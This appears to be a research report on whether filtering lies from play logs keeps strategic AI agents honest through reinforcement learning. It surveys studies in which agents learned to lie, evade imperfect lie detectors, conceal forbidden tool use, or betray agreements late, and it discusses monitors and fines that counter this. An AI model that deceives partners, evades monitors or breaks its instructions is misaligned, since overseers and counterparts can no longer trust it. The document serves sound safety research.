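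Language models that play without such a planner appear more vulnerable. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other country considered Turkey an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. The 24-billion-parameter model Mistral Small played the other six countries. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and both lies and sincere apologies worked markedly better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command succeeded 31% of the time. Filtering can't explain Mistral Small's susceptibility, because the model wasn't trained on filtered game logs.

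The experiment by Wang and colleagues is more encouraging for developers who filter, because a model learned to recognize toxic text without being trained to write it. A strategic agent could probably learn about lies the same way, by predicting the orders that follow a false promise.

A developer could test the effect of filtering by training the move-prediction model once on the full log and once on the filtered log. They could then give both versions the labeled lies from Peskov and colleagues' games and compare how often each predicts that the liar will keep the promise. The test should also include honest promises, because a model that predicts that every promise will be broken would do well on the lies but be useless as an ally.

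## Checking whether deception returns under reinforcement learning

Filtering demonstrations changes what an agent learns by imitation. If the developer then trains the agent by reinforcement learning (RL), and lying earns more reward than telling the truth, RL will tend to make lies more common again. How common they become depends on how much more reward lying earns, how strongly training keeps the agent close to its starting behaviour, and how often the agent lied before RL, which is the only one of these factors that filtering changes.

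### How reward amplifies a rare lie

Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the imitation-trained agent writes message y in context x, and R(y) the reward that follows. RL with a KL penalty of strength B looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[R(y)] − B · KL(π ‖ π₀).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the answer. Write the objective as a sum over messages, require the probabilities to add up to 1, and set the derivative for each message to zero. This gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/B + c, with the same constant c for every message. The best policy is therefore

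π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(y)/B) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

When the agent has one choice between a lie and a truth, Z cancels out of the odds:

odds of lying after RL = odds before RL × exp(Δ/B),

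where Δ is the extra reward for lying. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and the lie raises the chance of winning by 50 percentage points, so Δ is 0.5. With B at 0.1, RL multiplies the odds of lying by e⁵, or about 148. An agent that starts with a lie rate of 5% has odds of 1 to 19, which become 7.8 to 1, a lie rate of 89%. If a filter like CTRL-D first lowers the rate to 3.9%, the agent ends at 86%. With a far better filter that leaves 0.5%, it ends at 43%.

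A gap of 0.5 is large for a single message. The table also shows the final lie rate for smaller gaps, with B still at 0.1.

| Extra reward for lying | Start at 5% | Start at 3.9% | Start at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (lies are punished) | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 5% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 10% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 23% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 86% | 43% |

The filter keeps its full benefit if lying earns no extra reward, but a modest filter hardly matters if lying earns much more than honesty. Lowering the starting rate of lies from 5% to 3.9% has the same effect as lowering the extra reward from 0.5 to about 0.47. If the extra reward stays at 0.5, the agent would have to start with about one lie in 2,800 messages to end at 5%, and no detector for Diplomacy comes close to achieving that.

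The penalty matters as much as the reward, because only their ratio enters the formula. In the invented example where France promises to stay in Brest and then enters the Channel, England's departure is worth 0.08 to France. That gap would raise a 5% lie rate to about 10% with B at 0.1 and to 74% with B at 0.02.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the best possible policy, which real training may never reach. An RL algorithm can only reward lies that the agent tells during training. Suppose the algorithm plays each scenario 16 times, compares the results, and updates the agent after 64 scenarios. If the agent lies in 5% of its attempts, about 36 of the 64 scenarios will include at least one lie. If it lies in 0.5%, about five will. A good filter therefore slows the return of lying and may prevent it if training is short, but five scenarios per update are enough for the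 algorithm to detect that lying earns more reward.

Training can also overshoot. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the penalty is small and the model can't represent the ideal distribution, training tends to collapse onto a few successful outputs. An agent that should end at 43% might instead use one stock message, true or false, nearly every time. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training in which errors in the reward favour bad outputs. Any KL penalty keeps the share of bad outputs below 100%, but that share can approach 100% as the penalty shrinks.

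Rewards for winning may be too noisy to teach agents much. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave agents a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of each hidden-role game. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. Agents improved more reliably when the reward measured something specific, such as whether they had swayed other players' votes. Rewarding persuasion directly may therefore bring lies back faster than rewarding only wins.

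The formula's most important omission is that other players react to lies. It treats Δ as fixed, but a lie helps the agent only while people believe it. Suppose Δ is 0.5 for an agent that almost never lies and falls by 0.01 for each percentage point of lies, reaching zero when half of the agent's messages are false. With B at 0.1, the lie rate would still rise, but distrust would make it level off at about 29% from a start of 5%, 28% from a start of 3.9%, and 15% from a start of 0.5%.

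The risk of losing trust limits deception only if the agent trains against players who can learn to distrust it. In Diplomacy, a lie may hurt the liar later in the same game. An agent that trains against a fixed partner, or in games that end after one deal, never faces that consequence.

### Rewarding a good bargain

The idea that reward can teach an agent to deceive is older than large language models. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 conversations in which pairs of online workers divided a few books, hats and balls. Each worker had private values for the items, which could include zero. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate these conversations, then trained it further with its score in the negotiation as the reward. After every four RL updates they made one more update on the human conversations, which held the agent to human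 language much as a KL penalty would. (Mike Lewis, the first author, later worked on Cicero.)

The goal-driven agents sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later concede it. Lewis and colleagues had not designed this behaviour and concluded that the agents had learned to deceive by pursuing their goals. They also noted that the people in their data were "generally honest", so an imitator would give a deceptive message a low probability even when it would earn a high reward, as the formula describes.

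However, the paper gives examples but no rates, so it doesn't show how much more often the agent did this after RL than before. Some of its agents also simulated the rest of the conversation to choose messages with higher expected reward, which can be done without any RL.

Their scores show how much the training partner matters. The RL agent practised against a fixed copy of the imitator and beat it, averaging 7.1 points to 4.2. Against people, it scored 4.3 to their 5.0 and reached a deal in 67% of negotiations, compared with 77% for the imitator. Tactics that worked on the imitator evidently worked less well on people, who could refuse to deal.

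Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, measured honesty directly. A buyer and a seller haggle over an item such as a bag of rice. Each has a private price limit and sends a message and a price every round. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B using two RL algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they limit the size of each update. The reward was the model's share of the available profit, and training included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001.

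Another language model, GPT-5.2, was given both price limits and rated honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means withholding information without misleading anyone, 1 means making misleading claims that are technically true, and 0 means lying outright. Before training, the agent's average score was between 2.0 and 2.1. The table shows the change when the trained agent knew its partner's limit but the partner didn't know the agent's. The final scores are the starting average minus the reported drop.

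| Trained agent | Before RL | Drop | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | about 2.0 | 0.35 | about 1.7 |
| Buyer, CISPO | about 2.0 | 0.36 | about 1.7 |
| Seller, GRPO | about 2.0 | 0.44 | about 1.6 |
| Seller, CISPO | about 2.0 | 0.72 | about 1.3 |

Training that rewarded only profit was enough to move the agents from withholding information toward misleading their partners. The drop appeared for goods at all four price levels tested, from a few dollars to thousands, and it also appeared when using a second judge from another company.

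Part of the drop may come from how the judge scores conversations. When the researchers trained only the buyer, the untrained seller's honesty score also fell by about 0.1 in some comparisons. Some of the supposed dishonesty is also in the prices rather than the words. In one example, a bag of salt was worth at most $6.17 to the buyer. The trained seller said it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties" and asked for $7.00. The untrained seller sent a similar message but asked for $5.50. The judge gave the trained seller a 0 and the untrained seller a 2.

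To test how much the messages mattered, Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed them and let the agents exchange only prices. The buyer trained with CISPO lost nearly all of its price advantage over an uninformed seller. They conclude that the buyer learns to exploit the text channel during training. But the buyer trained with GRPO got almost the same prices from an uninformed seller with or without messages, so a buyer can get a better deal without misleading language.

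Reward scaling also matters. The researchers had replaced each raw profit with its rank among 16 attempts at the same scenario. When they used raw profits instead, the CISPO buyer's drop in honesty halved, while the GRPO buyer's drop shrank only from 0.35 to 0.30. Because of this rescaling, a coefficient of 0.001 can't be inserted directly into the formula as B, although it is small by any standard. The games were all one-shot, with no memory of earlier negotiations, so distrust could not build up between sales.

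### Rewarding a win

In hidden-role games, some players have to deceive to win, so the question is which kinds of deception RL encourages. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B in two stages. The model first imitated turns from games that three other language models had won. It then played three games, including a version of Werewolf, with a reward for winning and a KL penalty for diverging from the imitation-trained model. Its opponent in these games was always Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google.

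A language model that knew every player's role labeled the speeches in 720 test matches, half of them from three games that the agent had not trained on. The researchers also tested the agent on AI-LieDar, a non-game test that gives an assistant a reason to hide bad news, for example as a salesperson who knows about a faulty zipper. All figures are percentages.

| | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 RL updates | After 240 RL updates |
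|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speeches by hidden players** | | | | |
| Accuses a player it knows is innocent | 17 | 22 | 34 | 40 |
| States a fact about the game that it knows is false | 20 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Tells a white lie, such as feigned agreement | 7 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| **Games won as the hidden side** | | | | |
| Against Gemma-3-27B | 46 | 52 | 74 | 64 |
| Against Qwen3.8-27B, a new opponent | 27 | 38 | 38 | 36 |
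| **AI-LieDar conversations** | | | | |
| Truthful | 16 | 26 | 21 | 24 |
| Conceals or equivocates | 22 | 27 | 39 | 45 |
| States a falsehood | 62 | 47 | 40 | 31 |

(The second row excludes Undercover, a game in which the hidden players have a different secret word and copied the others' descriptions of theirs.)

RL changed the kind of deception more than the amount. He and colleagues suggest that the agents came to prefer accusations that the game record can't refute. A werewolf who says that the Seer seems suspicious is harder to catch than one who misreports yesterday's vote. The same shift appeared in AI-LieDar, where falsehoods fell by a third after imitation but evasion replaced them, and the share of truthful conversations didn't change significantly.

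A developer who measured only false statements would conclude that RL had made this agent more honest. The broken-commitment test for Diplomacy has the same weakness, since an agent rewarded for winning could score better on it by feigning friendship instead of making false promises about its moves.

The learned deception also worked mainly on the opponent it was learned against. The hidden side's win rate rose from 52% to 74% against the training opponent, Gemma-3-27B, but stayed at 37.5% against the new opponent. The honest majority's gains carried over, with its win rate against the new opponent rising from 41% to 57%. Between 180 and 240 updates, the hidden side made more false accusations but won fewer games. Testing such an agent only against its training opponent would overstate the danger it poses to new opponents, and counting only successful lies would miss its failed attempts to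 deceive.

Neither of these RL experiments started from human play. Ye and colleagues come closest. They kept the werewolves' lies in their human data, but then trained with Multi-agent KTO, a simpler method than RL. It collects speeches and moves from games among different agents, marks each as desirable or unacceptable, and trains the model to make the desirable ones more likely than a reference model would. A werewolf's speech counted as desirable if the werewolf then escaped the vote.

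Ye and colleagues measured how well the trained werewolves fooled GPT-4o in 50 games. GPT-4o's Witch, a villager with one dose of poison, wrongly poisoned a fellow villager 48% of the time, compared with 32% when the werewolves had learned only by imitation. GPT-4o's Seer checked a werewolf 57% of the time, compared with 60%. Both differences point toward better deception, but even the larger could be chance if each game is treated as one observation (24 of 50 against 16 of 50). Ye and colleagues didn't count lies, so their agent may have lied more often or just more skilfully.

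The table compares the starting points of the four studies.

| Study | Starting data | Lies filtered out? | Later training rewarded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | Human bargaining | No, but people were generally honest | Points in the negotiation | Feigned interest in worthless items, frequency unknown |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | General language model, no play logs | No | Share of the profit | Honesty fell by 0.35 to 0.72 on a scale of 0 to 4 |
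| He and colleagues | Winning turns by other language models | No | Winning | More false accusations, fewer refutable falsehoods |
| Ye and colleagues | Human Werewolf games | No | Speeches that escaped the vote, among other things | Opponents somewhat more misled |

None of these studies started from filtered human data, so they show that reward can teach or reshape deception, but not how much a filter would have helped. The second row also suggests a limit on any filter for play logs. Qwen3-8B could already mislead a buyer without special training on human negotiations, because it had learned about bargaining from its general training text. An agent built on such a model would start RL with some tendency to lie even if the play log contained no deception.

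Agents can become more deceptive even without any change to their weights. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after seeing their results. When the rules allowed deception, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after it revised its strategy, and it made more deceptive claims. Data filters and KL penalties do not act on this kind of learning.

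### Why Cicero is not a counterexample

Cicero broke few commitments after RL, but this doesn't show that honesty learned from filtered data survives RL, because RL never trained its messages. Bakhtin and colleagues describe an RL stage that taught the planner which moves and positions are valuable in a version of Diplomacy without talk. No message earned a reward, so RL could not reinforce lying even where it would have helped Cicero win.

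RL could still have made Cicero's promises less reliable indirectly, by teaching the planner which betrayals are profitable.

Cicero selected some messages by their value during play, but discarding the three worst of eight candidates can raise the share of lies only a little. If 5% of the candidates are lies and the check never discards one, 5% × 8/5, or 8%, of the messages sent are lies. In the example with a reward gap of 0.5, RL multiplied the odds of lying by 148. Cicero is therefore evidence that an agent can play well when its messages are kept out of RL, but not that its honesty would have survived RL on messages.

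### Does a cleaner start survive later training?

No published experiment appears to have trained agents on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same play log and then given both the same RL. The closest evidence comes from pretraining general language models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different versions of the same web text. One version excluded most documents about AI, about 9% of the data. Another kept everything and added synthetic stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, about 1% of the data.

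Each model then had to choose between a good and a bad action in situations involving, for example, deception or avoiding shutdown. On questions based on articles about AI safety, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered text and 9% for the model trained with added good examples.

Next, all of the models received identical further training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt also asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model with added good examples 9%. The difference in starting data therefore survived, though in weakened form. Before the further training, the unfiltered model's odds of choosing the bad action were about eight times as high as the other model's, and afterwards they were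 about five times as high. (The comparison is rough because the prompts differed.)

The KL formula suggests that some of the difference between two agents would persist through RL. If they get the same rewards and the same penalty, RL multiplies their odds of lying by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds stays the same. Training on pairs of answers uses direct preference optimization, which researchers derived from that formula.

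After the further training, the model trained with added good examples still did substantially better than the filtered one, and combining the two approaches worked about as well as adding examples alone. This suggests that a developer working with play logs might gain more from adding honest messages sent before attacks, which human logs lack, than from removing a few more lies.

In one unexpected result, a model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI chose the bad action more often at first, 51% of the time, but did better than the unfiltered model after further training. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can more easily target behaviour that was common in a model's earlier training data. If so, removing every lie from a log might make it harder to train an agent out of lying later, though that is speculation.

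The experiment by He and colleagues provides a second hint, this time from actual RL. Imitating winning turns raised the share of truthful conversations in AI-LieDar from 16% to 26%, and the share was still 24% after 240 updates of RL on game outcomes. Some of the honesty gained through imitation therefore survived RL, but the reward applied only to the games, not to the AI-LieDar conversations.

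The pretraining evidence has the same problem. Tice and colleagues' further training favoured safe and helpful answers, and nothing in it rewarded deception. A strategic agent, however, may earn a reward every time a lie works. These studies give some reason to think that a filter's effects last when later training is neutral or favours honesty, but they don't test whether those effects last when it rewards deception.

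### An experiment that would decide it

The conversations that Lewis and colleagues collected would suit a first test. They are public, took place between people, and include both players' private values. If a player claims to need the ball when it is worth nothing to them, a program can detect the lie without a label from the sender or a guess from a judge.

1. **Make several versions of the data.** One version keeps everything. Another removes every false claim about value, and a third removes only those that an ordinary text-based detector flags. In a fourth, the researchers delete the same number of messages at random, to separate the effect of fewer lies from the effect of less data. Because the original workers were generally honest, they may also need a version with lies repeated until these make up 5% or more.

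2. **Train the same model on each version, then apply identical RL.** The reward, the KL coefficient and the number of updates should all be the same. The researchers should repeat the experiment with several penalties, including none. They should also use two kinds of partner: a fixed one, and one that remembers past deals and can stop trusting a liar.

3. **Measure lies throughout training.** At each checkpoint, the program compares the agent's claims with its values. It should count feigned interest and evasive answers separately from plain falsehoods, since RL may replace one with another. Some of the test partners should be people or models that the agent has never met.

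4. **Compare the odds of lying, not just the final percentages.** If the ratio between the filtered and unfiltered agents' odds stays constant, the formula is a good guide, and a developer can calculate how much filtering a given reward will undo. If the ratio shrinks toward 1, RL is erasing the starting data. If the filtered agent hardly lies at all while the other's lies multiply, RL has too few examples to learn from, and filtering protects the agent for at least that much training.

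The comparison between the full data and the perfectly cleaned data should come first, because it needs the fewest runs. In ten similar RL runs by He and colleagues, win rates had a standard deviation of about two to three percentage points. If lie rates vary by three points, detecting the difference between 89% and 86% would take about 16 runs for each version of the data, while detecting one as large as that between 89% and 43% would take two or three. If even a perfect filter made no difference to the trained agent, there would be little reason to spend money testing weaker ones.

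A second test should use Diplomacy, where lies concern future moves and a betrayed player can retaliate. Peskov and colleagues' games have the necessary deception labels, but their 17,289 messages may be too few to teach a model to negotiate. The researchers would therefore probably have to start from a general language model. They would also have to reward the messages by training the dialogue model on game results. Rewarding only the moves, as Meta did, would not show whether deception returns under reinforcement learning.

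## Keeping deception down while reinforcement learning continues

Filtering lowers the rate at which an agent lies when reinforcement learning (RL) begins. RL then multiplies the odds of lying by exp(Δ/B), so a developer can also work on Δ, the extra reward for lying, and on B, the strength of the KL penalty. The direct way to lower Δ is to fine the agent for lies. If each fine is p, and a detector catches a share r of lies without ever flagging a truth, the gap becomes

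Δ′ = Δ − p·r.

With Δ at 0.5 and B at 0.1, RL without fines raises the lie rate from 5% to 89%. If each detected lie is fined p = 1 and the detector catches a share r = 0.7 of lies, Δ′ is −0.2 and the rate falls to 0.7%. In this calculation, using a mediocre detector to fine lies during RL reduces lying more than using an excellent one only to filter the data. However, r may not stay at 0.7, because RL also changes which lies the agent tells.

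### An honesty term in the reward

Abdulhai and colleagues put their measure of deception, belief misalignment, into the reward. They had language models play both sides of four kinds of conversation: a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two players divide books, hats and balls. When the speakers had no instruction to deceive, a language model acting as judge rated their messages deceptive about 26% of the time.

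Ordinary instruction training did not reliably reduce deception. In the house task, belief misalignment (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) was 0.20 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.67 for the version trained to follow instructions. When told to be honest, that version scored 0.75.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the house task, where the seller knows five facts about the house, such as whether it has a garage. They tried imitation, KTO (the simpler alternative to RL that Ye and colleagues adapted for Werewolf), and two RL algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO. Each run is named for what it optimized.

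| Training | Aim | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruction-tuned model) | | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | Copy the dialogues | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation | Copy a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO | Task success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO | Task success and honesty | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE | Honesty | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO | Honesty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The PPO-trained model's deception score is 77.6% lower than the instruction-tuned model's. Imitating filtered dialogues achieved nearly two thirds of that reduction with almost no loss of task reward, so filtering worked well here as a first step.

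PPO's task reward was about a quarter lower than the instruction-tuned model's. Abdulhai and colleagues say this is not a significant sacrifice, but if the averages cover all 2,400 or so held-out dialogues, the gap is much too large to be due to chance. Training for honesty may not have caused the drop, since reward fell just as much in the KTO run that was trained only for task success.

The 77.6% figure also depends on where the scale starts. Raw scores in the house task ran from about −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear, a conversation that left the buyer no better or worse informed would score 0.67. The instruction-tuned model's average of 0.49 would then mean that it already left buyers somewhat better informed, and that PPO made it much more informative. That is a good result, but it doesn't show that PPO removed three quarters of the lies.

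The best run apparently had no competing reward for making the sale. A strategic agent would have one, so the KTO run that aimed both to reduce deception and to make the sale may be the better guide. It scored 0.29, slightly worse than filtered imitation.

In Diplomacy, a program could penalize the agent for promises that contradict its recorded plan. Detecting false assurances of friendship would require another judge, and training would push the agent toward whatever that judge accepts.

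### Lie detectors that label the training data

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector influences the reward. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

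The detector was a logistic regression on the language model's internal activations. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, with true labels they supplied, then used it to help label the rest. They scored an undetected lie 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. These scores represent reviewers who like a convincing lie but reject one when the detector alerts them.

Agents trained with GRPO, an RL algorithm in which the model tries out its own answers, became overwhelmingly deceptive when recall was below about 70%. If every lie were equally likely to escape detection, honesty would earn more reward than lying whenever recall exceeded one third, because a lie would earn 2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r on average, where r is recall.

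The likely explanation is that detectors consistently miss some lies, and RL makes those lies more common. In the opening example with a fine of 1, suppose overall recall is still 70%, but the detector never catches one particular tenth of the lies. These make up only 0.5% of the agent's messages at the start, but they keep their full extra reward of 0.5, so the agent would end up lying 44% of the time instead of 0.7%.

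The outcome in Cundy and Gleave's experiments depended on recall, the KL penalty and how much the algorithm explored.

| Algorithm | Detector recall | KL coefficient | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | Standard (0.1) | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | Standard (0.1) | 93% |
| GRPO | About 70% | Below 0.05 | About 90% |
| GRPO | About 70% | High | Close to zero |
| DPO | 82% | Standard (0.1) | 15% |

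The KL coefficient mattered much less when recall was about 90%. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on fixed pairs of answers and never has it try out its own, so the model has little chance to discover deceptive answers that the detector misses. At realistic recall, fewer than 25% of the model's answers were deceptive. But DPO also gives a strategic agent less chance to discover good strategies.

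The KL penalty helped because Cundy and Gleave started from chat models already trained to be honest. For an agent trained on play logs, filtering the demonstrations makes a strong KL penalty more useful.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies. CTRL-D catches only 24% of human lies in Diplomacy, but a developer can catch a larger share of an agent's lies by comparing its messages with its recorded plans and reading its activations. A rate above 90% seems possible for explicit promises but much less likely for flattery or feigned loyalty.

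The experiments used one dataset, single answers and models with at most 8 billion parameters. All the lies directly contradicted the background information. Larger models may make detectors more accurate, but they may also need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. In one comparison, giving GRPO a more accurate model of the rewards generally led to more deception at the same recall.

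### Changing what the evaluator rewards

During RL, an agent can learn to evade a fixed detector. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the monitor along with the agent. They attribute deception to evaluators who judge the outcome without examining how the agent reached it. Their monitor is a language model that reads the whole record, then either reports no problem or makes an accusation that quotes the relevant behaviour and evidence. A second, fixed language model verifies the report.

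The agent's reward is R − λV, where R is the task reward, V is the verifier's score for the monitor's accusation (counted as zero if the accusation fails), and λ sets the size of the penalty. The monitor earns points for accusations that the verifier upholds and loses points for inventing problems or missing them.

Li and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the agent will be honest at equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the monitor can gain by changing its behaviour. The penalty for deception must exceed the gain from it, and the verifier's error must be less than half the score for a correct accusation. The proof also assumes that some honest policy does as well as any other by the true standard of success. This assumption is reasonable for an assistant whose employer wants honest work, but if the standard is winning at Diplomacy, the best policy may include a few lies, and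 the guarantee would no longer follow.

The experiments covered three tasks. In the role-playing task, the agent has a private record of its own past misconduct, and a client asks about the consequences. In the other two, the agent answers questions or shops online with access to useful tools that the instructions forbid it to use. The table gives the range across three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

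| | Role-playing: deception rate | Questions: share of episodes with forbidden tool use | Shopping: forbidden calls per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69–88% | 0.1–0.9% | 1.4–5.2 |
| After RL for task success | 31–93% | 99.7–100% | 1.0–1.2 |
| After training with the adaptive monitor | 6–9% | 0.0% | 0.00 |

Li and colleagues write that RL drove deception to nearly 100% in all three tasks, but their figures show this only for question answering. In role-playing, RL raised the rate from 88% to 93% for one model and lowered it from 69% to 31% for another. The near-100% figure for question answering measures how often agents used the forbidden tool, which isn't necessarily deceptive. The agents concealed that use in only 5% to 15% of episodes.

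Agents trained with the adaptive monitor answered 38% to 47% of questions and completed 67% to 86% of purchases correctly without using forbidden tools, while agents trained only for task success almost never did either. A 3-billion-parameter monitor also worked for an 8-billion-parameter agent, whose deception rate in role-playing was 5.6%.

Freezing the monitor gave erratic results. With the same accusation format and verifier, one model's role-playing deception rate was 22% and another's was 97%. With a simpler fixed monitor, deception fell at first and then rose sharply, so a developer who stopped checking after the early improvement would have missed the rise.

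The method depends on evidence in the record. Li and colleagues' monitor could read the private account of the misconduct and the agent's reasoning. In Diplomacy, it would need the agent's planned moves and conversations with every player. The verifier also rejected 9% to 24% of valid reports and approved 1% to 7% of invalid ones, depending on the model used. None of the tasks had opponents who could lie in return or walk away from a deal.

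### Keeping messages out of the reward

Developers can use penalties and monitoring to try to outweigh the reward an agent gets for lying. They can instead choose not to reward any messages and to base each message on the agent's planned moves, as Meta did with Cicero. Reinforcement learning then can't reinforce false promises, but the agent can still break a promise that was sincere when it was sent if the planner later chooses different moves.

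Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, used a rule that closes this gap. Their Diplomacy agents agree on formal contracts instead of writing messages. Let R be the set of actions that a contract allows. After agreeing to it, an agent chooses from the restricted policy

π_R(a) = π(a) / Σ π(a′) for a in R, and 0 otherwise,

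where the sum covers all the actions a′ in R. Suppose an agent would support its neighbour with probability 30%, hold with 20% and attack with 50%. A promise not to attack changes these to 60%, 40% and zero.

A developer could apply the same rule to an agent that negotiates in English if a program can reliably extract the agent's promises. The rule is stricter than Cicero's small penalty for going back on a conversation. The agent would also have to avoid promising too much, since it could no longer break its word when something unexpected happened.

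Separating talk from moves probably makes agents somewhat weaker. Kramár and colleagues list this separation as a limitation of their own agents, which learned their strategy for moves without communication. They suggest that developing the two together might produce stronger agents, but the reward would then influence the messages again.

An agent that always keeps its agreements is also easy to exploit. Kramár and colleagues tested their contract-keeping agents against "Conditional Deviators", which agree to contracts and then pick whatever action looks best, assuming the other side will comply. The deviators won two to three times as often.

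### Partners that punish broken agreements

The deviators did so well because nobody responded to a broken contract. Kramár and colleagues built two kinds of agent that do. A Binary Negotiator refuses all further deals with a player who has broken a contract with it, a reaction that DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, a plain-language account of the research, describes as mild. A Sanctioning Agent attacks the deviator's chances for the rest of the game by choosing the action that maximizes

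Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where Vᵢ is its own estimated chance of winning, Vⱼ is the deviator's, and α is 1. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20% chance and the deviator 25%, while another gives them 17% and 15%. An ordinary agent picks the first move. A Sanctioning Agent picks the second, giving up three percentage points to cost the deviator ten.

The researchers tested every mix of the two sides, from one deviator to six. Refusing further deals greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctions worked better, and when most players were Sanctioning Agents, a deviator won less often than they did.

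Deviators that break contracts at the first opportunity are unsophisticated opponents, so Kramár and colleagues also built a "Learned Deviator". It keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one exceeds one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. They tuned both thresholds for games against six Sanctioning Agents, playing more than 40,000 games for each setting.

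| | Peace contracts | Contracts that specify every move |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the Learned Deviator honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Its advantage in win rate over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |

Breaking agreements still helped slightly, but only rarely and late in the game. In the few games where the Learned Deviator broke a contract, it won more than half the time, though it may already have been in a strong position.

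Punishment also hurts the punisher. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to equilibrium, because its members have some incentive to break contracts or to stop punishing others. If all the agents kept learning, cooperation could gradually decay. Playing repeatedly against the same opponents, or keeping records of players' reputations, might make cooperation more stable.

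In an RL run, the developer can prevent this decay by keeping the punishing partners fixed while the agent learns. But the partners can only punish what they can detect. Kramár and colleagues' agents could check every contract against the board, whereas most human lies in Diplomacy don't mention a move. The Learned Deviator adjusted only two thresholds, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would learn if RL could change everything it says.

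The late betrayals suggest combining punishment by other players with fines from the developer. Players can punish a lie in the middle of the game, but a fine works just as well on the last turn.

### Monitoring the agent during training

Any of these methods can fail partway through a run, so the developer needs measurements that don't depend on the detector or monitor in the reward. Cundy and Gleave likewise recommend a separate monitor to check whether the model has adapted to the one used for labeling.

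One way to measure deception is to test the agent in a fixed set of situations where lying would benefit it. For Diplomacy, these could be a few hundred positions where the value function predicts a large gain from a false promise, including many near the end of the game. Each checkpoint (a saved version of the agent) negotiates from these positions, and a program compares its promises with its recorded plans. The developer should keep the positions out of training.

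The other measurement comes from people labeling a random sample of messages from ordinary games for deception. The labelers should see the agent's plan and its conversations with other players, but not whether the detector flagged a message. The sample must include messages that the detector did not flag, because any lies that the agent has learned to hide from the detector will be among them.

Suppose the agent lied in 1% of its messages before RL, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 3%. In a sample of 100 labeled messages, the expected number of lies rises only from one to three, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The table shows how larger samples help.

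| Messages labeled | Raise an alarm at | Chance of an alarm if the rate is still 1% | Chance of an alarm if the rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 lies | 8% | 58% |
| 300 | 7 lies | 3% | 80% |
| 600 | 12 lies | 2% | 95% |

About 300 messages per checkpoint are enough if the labels are accurate, the messages are independent and the 1% starting rate is well established. If the starting rate is also estimated from a sample, each of the two samples needs about 600 messages. If labelers recognize 80% of lies and wrongly flag 0.5% of truths, the developer needs nearly twice as many messages. Taking five messages from each game, with a correlation of 0.1 between their labels, raises the number needed by another 40%.

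The test situations need far fewer messages because lies are more common there. If the lie rate in them rises from 10% to 30%, 25 independent messages with an alarm set at six lies work as well as 300 random ones. But the test situations can't replace the random sample, because an agent may start lying in situations the developer never thought to include.

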